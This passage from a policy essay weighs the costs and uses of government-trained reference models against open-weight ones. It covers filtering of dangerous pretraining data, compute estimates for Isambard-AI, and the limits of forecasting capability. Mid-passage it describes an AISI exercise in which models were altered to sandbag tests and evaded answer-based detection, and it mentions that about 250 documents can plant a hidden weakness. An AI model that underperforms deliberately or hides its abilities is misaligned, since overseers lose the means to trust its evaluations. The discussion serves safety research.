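The team then trained the filtered models further on the missing sequences. After 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which cost $47 to $79, even the largest model predicted viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart. A developer who releases the weights of such a model therefore can't rely on filtering alone to stop a determined user who has the data, most of which is public.

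Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be chance. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to its predictions of viral sequences. The tests also measure how well a model predicts proteins, which is only a rough guide to the harm it could do.

The experiment needed little computing by the standards of AI research. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and each of the 23 models was trained on 315 billion tokens. At the 34% chip utilisation the team assumed for its cost estimates, training all 23 would take roughly 20,000 GPU hours, or less than four hours on the entire machine.

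Filtering has also been popular with researchers working on ordinary language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI with Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained models without text that could help with biological weapons. An AISI co-author told the University of Oxford (2025) that filtering left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even if someone tried to train it further. That claim now looks too strong, because Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of the study's retraining runs would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. The original study also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when a search tool supplied it.

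Developers run such experiments too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful material about weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%. A government that can train its own pairs of models can check such a figure itself.

Other experiments need a deliberately altered model but not one trained from scratch. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team altered five models so that some underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. Training the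 models a little on the test task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging.

AISI could score this exercise because it knew which models its own staff had altered. With a company's model, nobody outside the company would know the right answer. The exercise also shows that a good forecast would be most useful when a model convincingly imitates a weaker one, because an unexpectedly low overall score might then be the main clue.

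### Apertus and OLMo

Two families of language models already come close to being public reference models. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute's open models, about half of it from Nvidia.

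The table compares versions from 2025 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI tested in December 2026. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| | Apertus 70B | OLMo 3 32B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026; weights in November |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 trillion tokens | not public |
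| Training compute (operations) | about 6 × 10²⁴ | about 1 × 10²⁴ | not public |
| Weights | public | public | public |
| Training data and code | public | public | not public |
| Roughly comparable model | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024), on general language tests | Qwen3 32B (April 2025), on reasoning tests | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on simulated networks |

Comparisons based mainly on the builders' own tests put these versions of Apertus and OLMo roughly level with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B respectively, which came out about 29 and 20 months before December 2026. Apertus and OLMo are further behind the best closed models, because neither Llama 3.1 70B nor Qwen3 32B led the field when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far closer to the frontier, but its training data are secret.

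Both families are good enough for studying leaked questions on older tests. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in OLMo's training data that match the model's answers word for word. Neither family would help much in judging whether a frontier model had underperformed on a 32-step network attack.

Public bodies also have to be more careful about data than some companies have been. Apertus's builders left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it. That was probably right for a publicly funded model, but it makes Apertus a less exact guide to models trained under looser rules.

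### What Isambard-AI could train

If a government gave the whole of Isambard-AI to one training run for 30 days, the total would be

5,448 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The 0.4 is the share of each chip's peak speed that training achieves. Maiwald and colleagues cite measurements of 38–43% for a large Meta training run. They assumed a more cautious 34%, which lowers the total to about 4.7 × 10²⁴. At either rate, a month on the machine could produce a model about the size of Apertus.

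Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations. That many operations would take all of Isambard-AI about 18 months, or 21 at the lower utilisation. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

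Anthropic's disclosure makes public training look more feasible than it did. In well under 18 months, a country with one large supercomputer could perform as much computation as was used to train some frontier models, though it would be much less likely to produce equally capable models.

### A floor, not a forecast

The main objection to a reference model is that companies' unpublished methods matter more than their chips. If so, a public model shows what anyone could achieve with a given amount of computing, but is little help in judging what a particular company has achieved.

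Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a public team whose methods were a year behind would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations to match what a leading company could do with 10²⁴.

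Later training can also change a model's ability a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. An overseer who forecast o3's score from its loss and GPT-4o's record would have underestimated it by 22 points.

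Pretraining loss has become harder to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend through 2026 would have underestimated the pace by a factor of seven. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and a different text might show a smaller change. The trend also plots loss against time rather than compute, so some of the acceleration may come from larger training runs, which a forecast based on compute would have allowed for.

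Small models may not give a fair test of published methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some techniques barely help in a small training run but help a great deal in a large one. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A public body that fitted its curve to small models would miss most of that gain.

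The objection is therefore mostly right about prediction. The public model's score still has some use as a floor, because secret methods should make a company's model better than the public one. If a new frontier model scored below Apertus on a chemistry test, the tester should suspect a filter, a fault or sandbagging. The developer might also have removed the relevant material from the training data, as Chen and colleagues did, so the tester would have to ask the developer. But the floor is so far below the frontier that it would catch only crude failures, and a model that hid a year's worth of progress would still easily score above it.

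The company's own earlier models are a better guide for an overseer trying to spot an oddly low score, because they were built with many of the same methods. Ho and colleagues' technique puts models on one scale even when they were given different tests, without assuming anything about how computing turns into ability. CAISI's trend line of American models works in a similar way. The AI Office could also ask each company for the loss and training compute of its last few models.

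The objection is much weaker against the other uses. Maiwald and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their data, so Anthropic's or OpenAI's secret methods could not have affected the difference between them. Such a comparison may not hold for a much larger model, but training at several sizes gives some evidence of whether it would.

### Cost, misuse and age

At the earlier estimate of £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU hour, a 30-day run on all of Isambard-AI would cost £4 million to £5 million, before staff, data and failed attempts. That is about 7% of AISI's annual budget. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU hours and cost £73 million to £87 million, more than AISI's whole annual budget. It would also displace nearly all other users of the machine. British start-ups alone applied for about as many hours in three months.

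A government could share the cost of training a reference model with others, or pay the builders of Apertus or OLMo to add what testers need, such as extra saved checkpoints or a second version trained without a chosen category of text. Paying these builders would cost far less than training a new national model, and they already have experienced teams.

Publishing a reference model could also help people who want to misuse it. A general model at the level of Apertus adds little to this risk while anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The risk is greater with specialised models, and Maiwald and colleagues decided not to release their weights, filtered data or retraining code. They published detailed methods, so another laboratory could repeat the work, but outsiders can't examine the models. For dangerous subjects, a public body could share the weights only with other governments' institutes.

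Age is a more serious problem for a model used as a yardstick. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A public model that took a year to plan, fund and train would be well behind the frontier before anyone used it. Training a new one every year would help, and using the same text and computing power each time would measure how much published methods had improved, though not unpublished ones.

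Experimental results last longer. The 2025 finding that about 250 documents can plant a hidden weakness in a model came from models already far from the frontier, but it remains useful because it concerns how training works. Researchers should repeat the experiment as training methods change.

Downloaded open-weight models are the best choice for much of the remaining work. They are more capable than any fully public model, cost the government nothing to train, and are only months behind the frontier. Public training is worth paying for when the question depends on what went into the model from the start, and the protein study suggests that a few thousand GPU hours per model can be enough. A single large national reference model would be much harder to justify.
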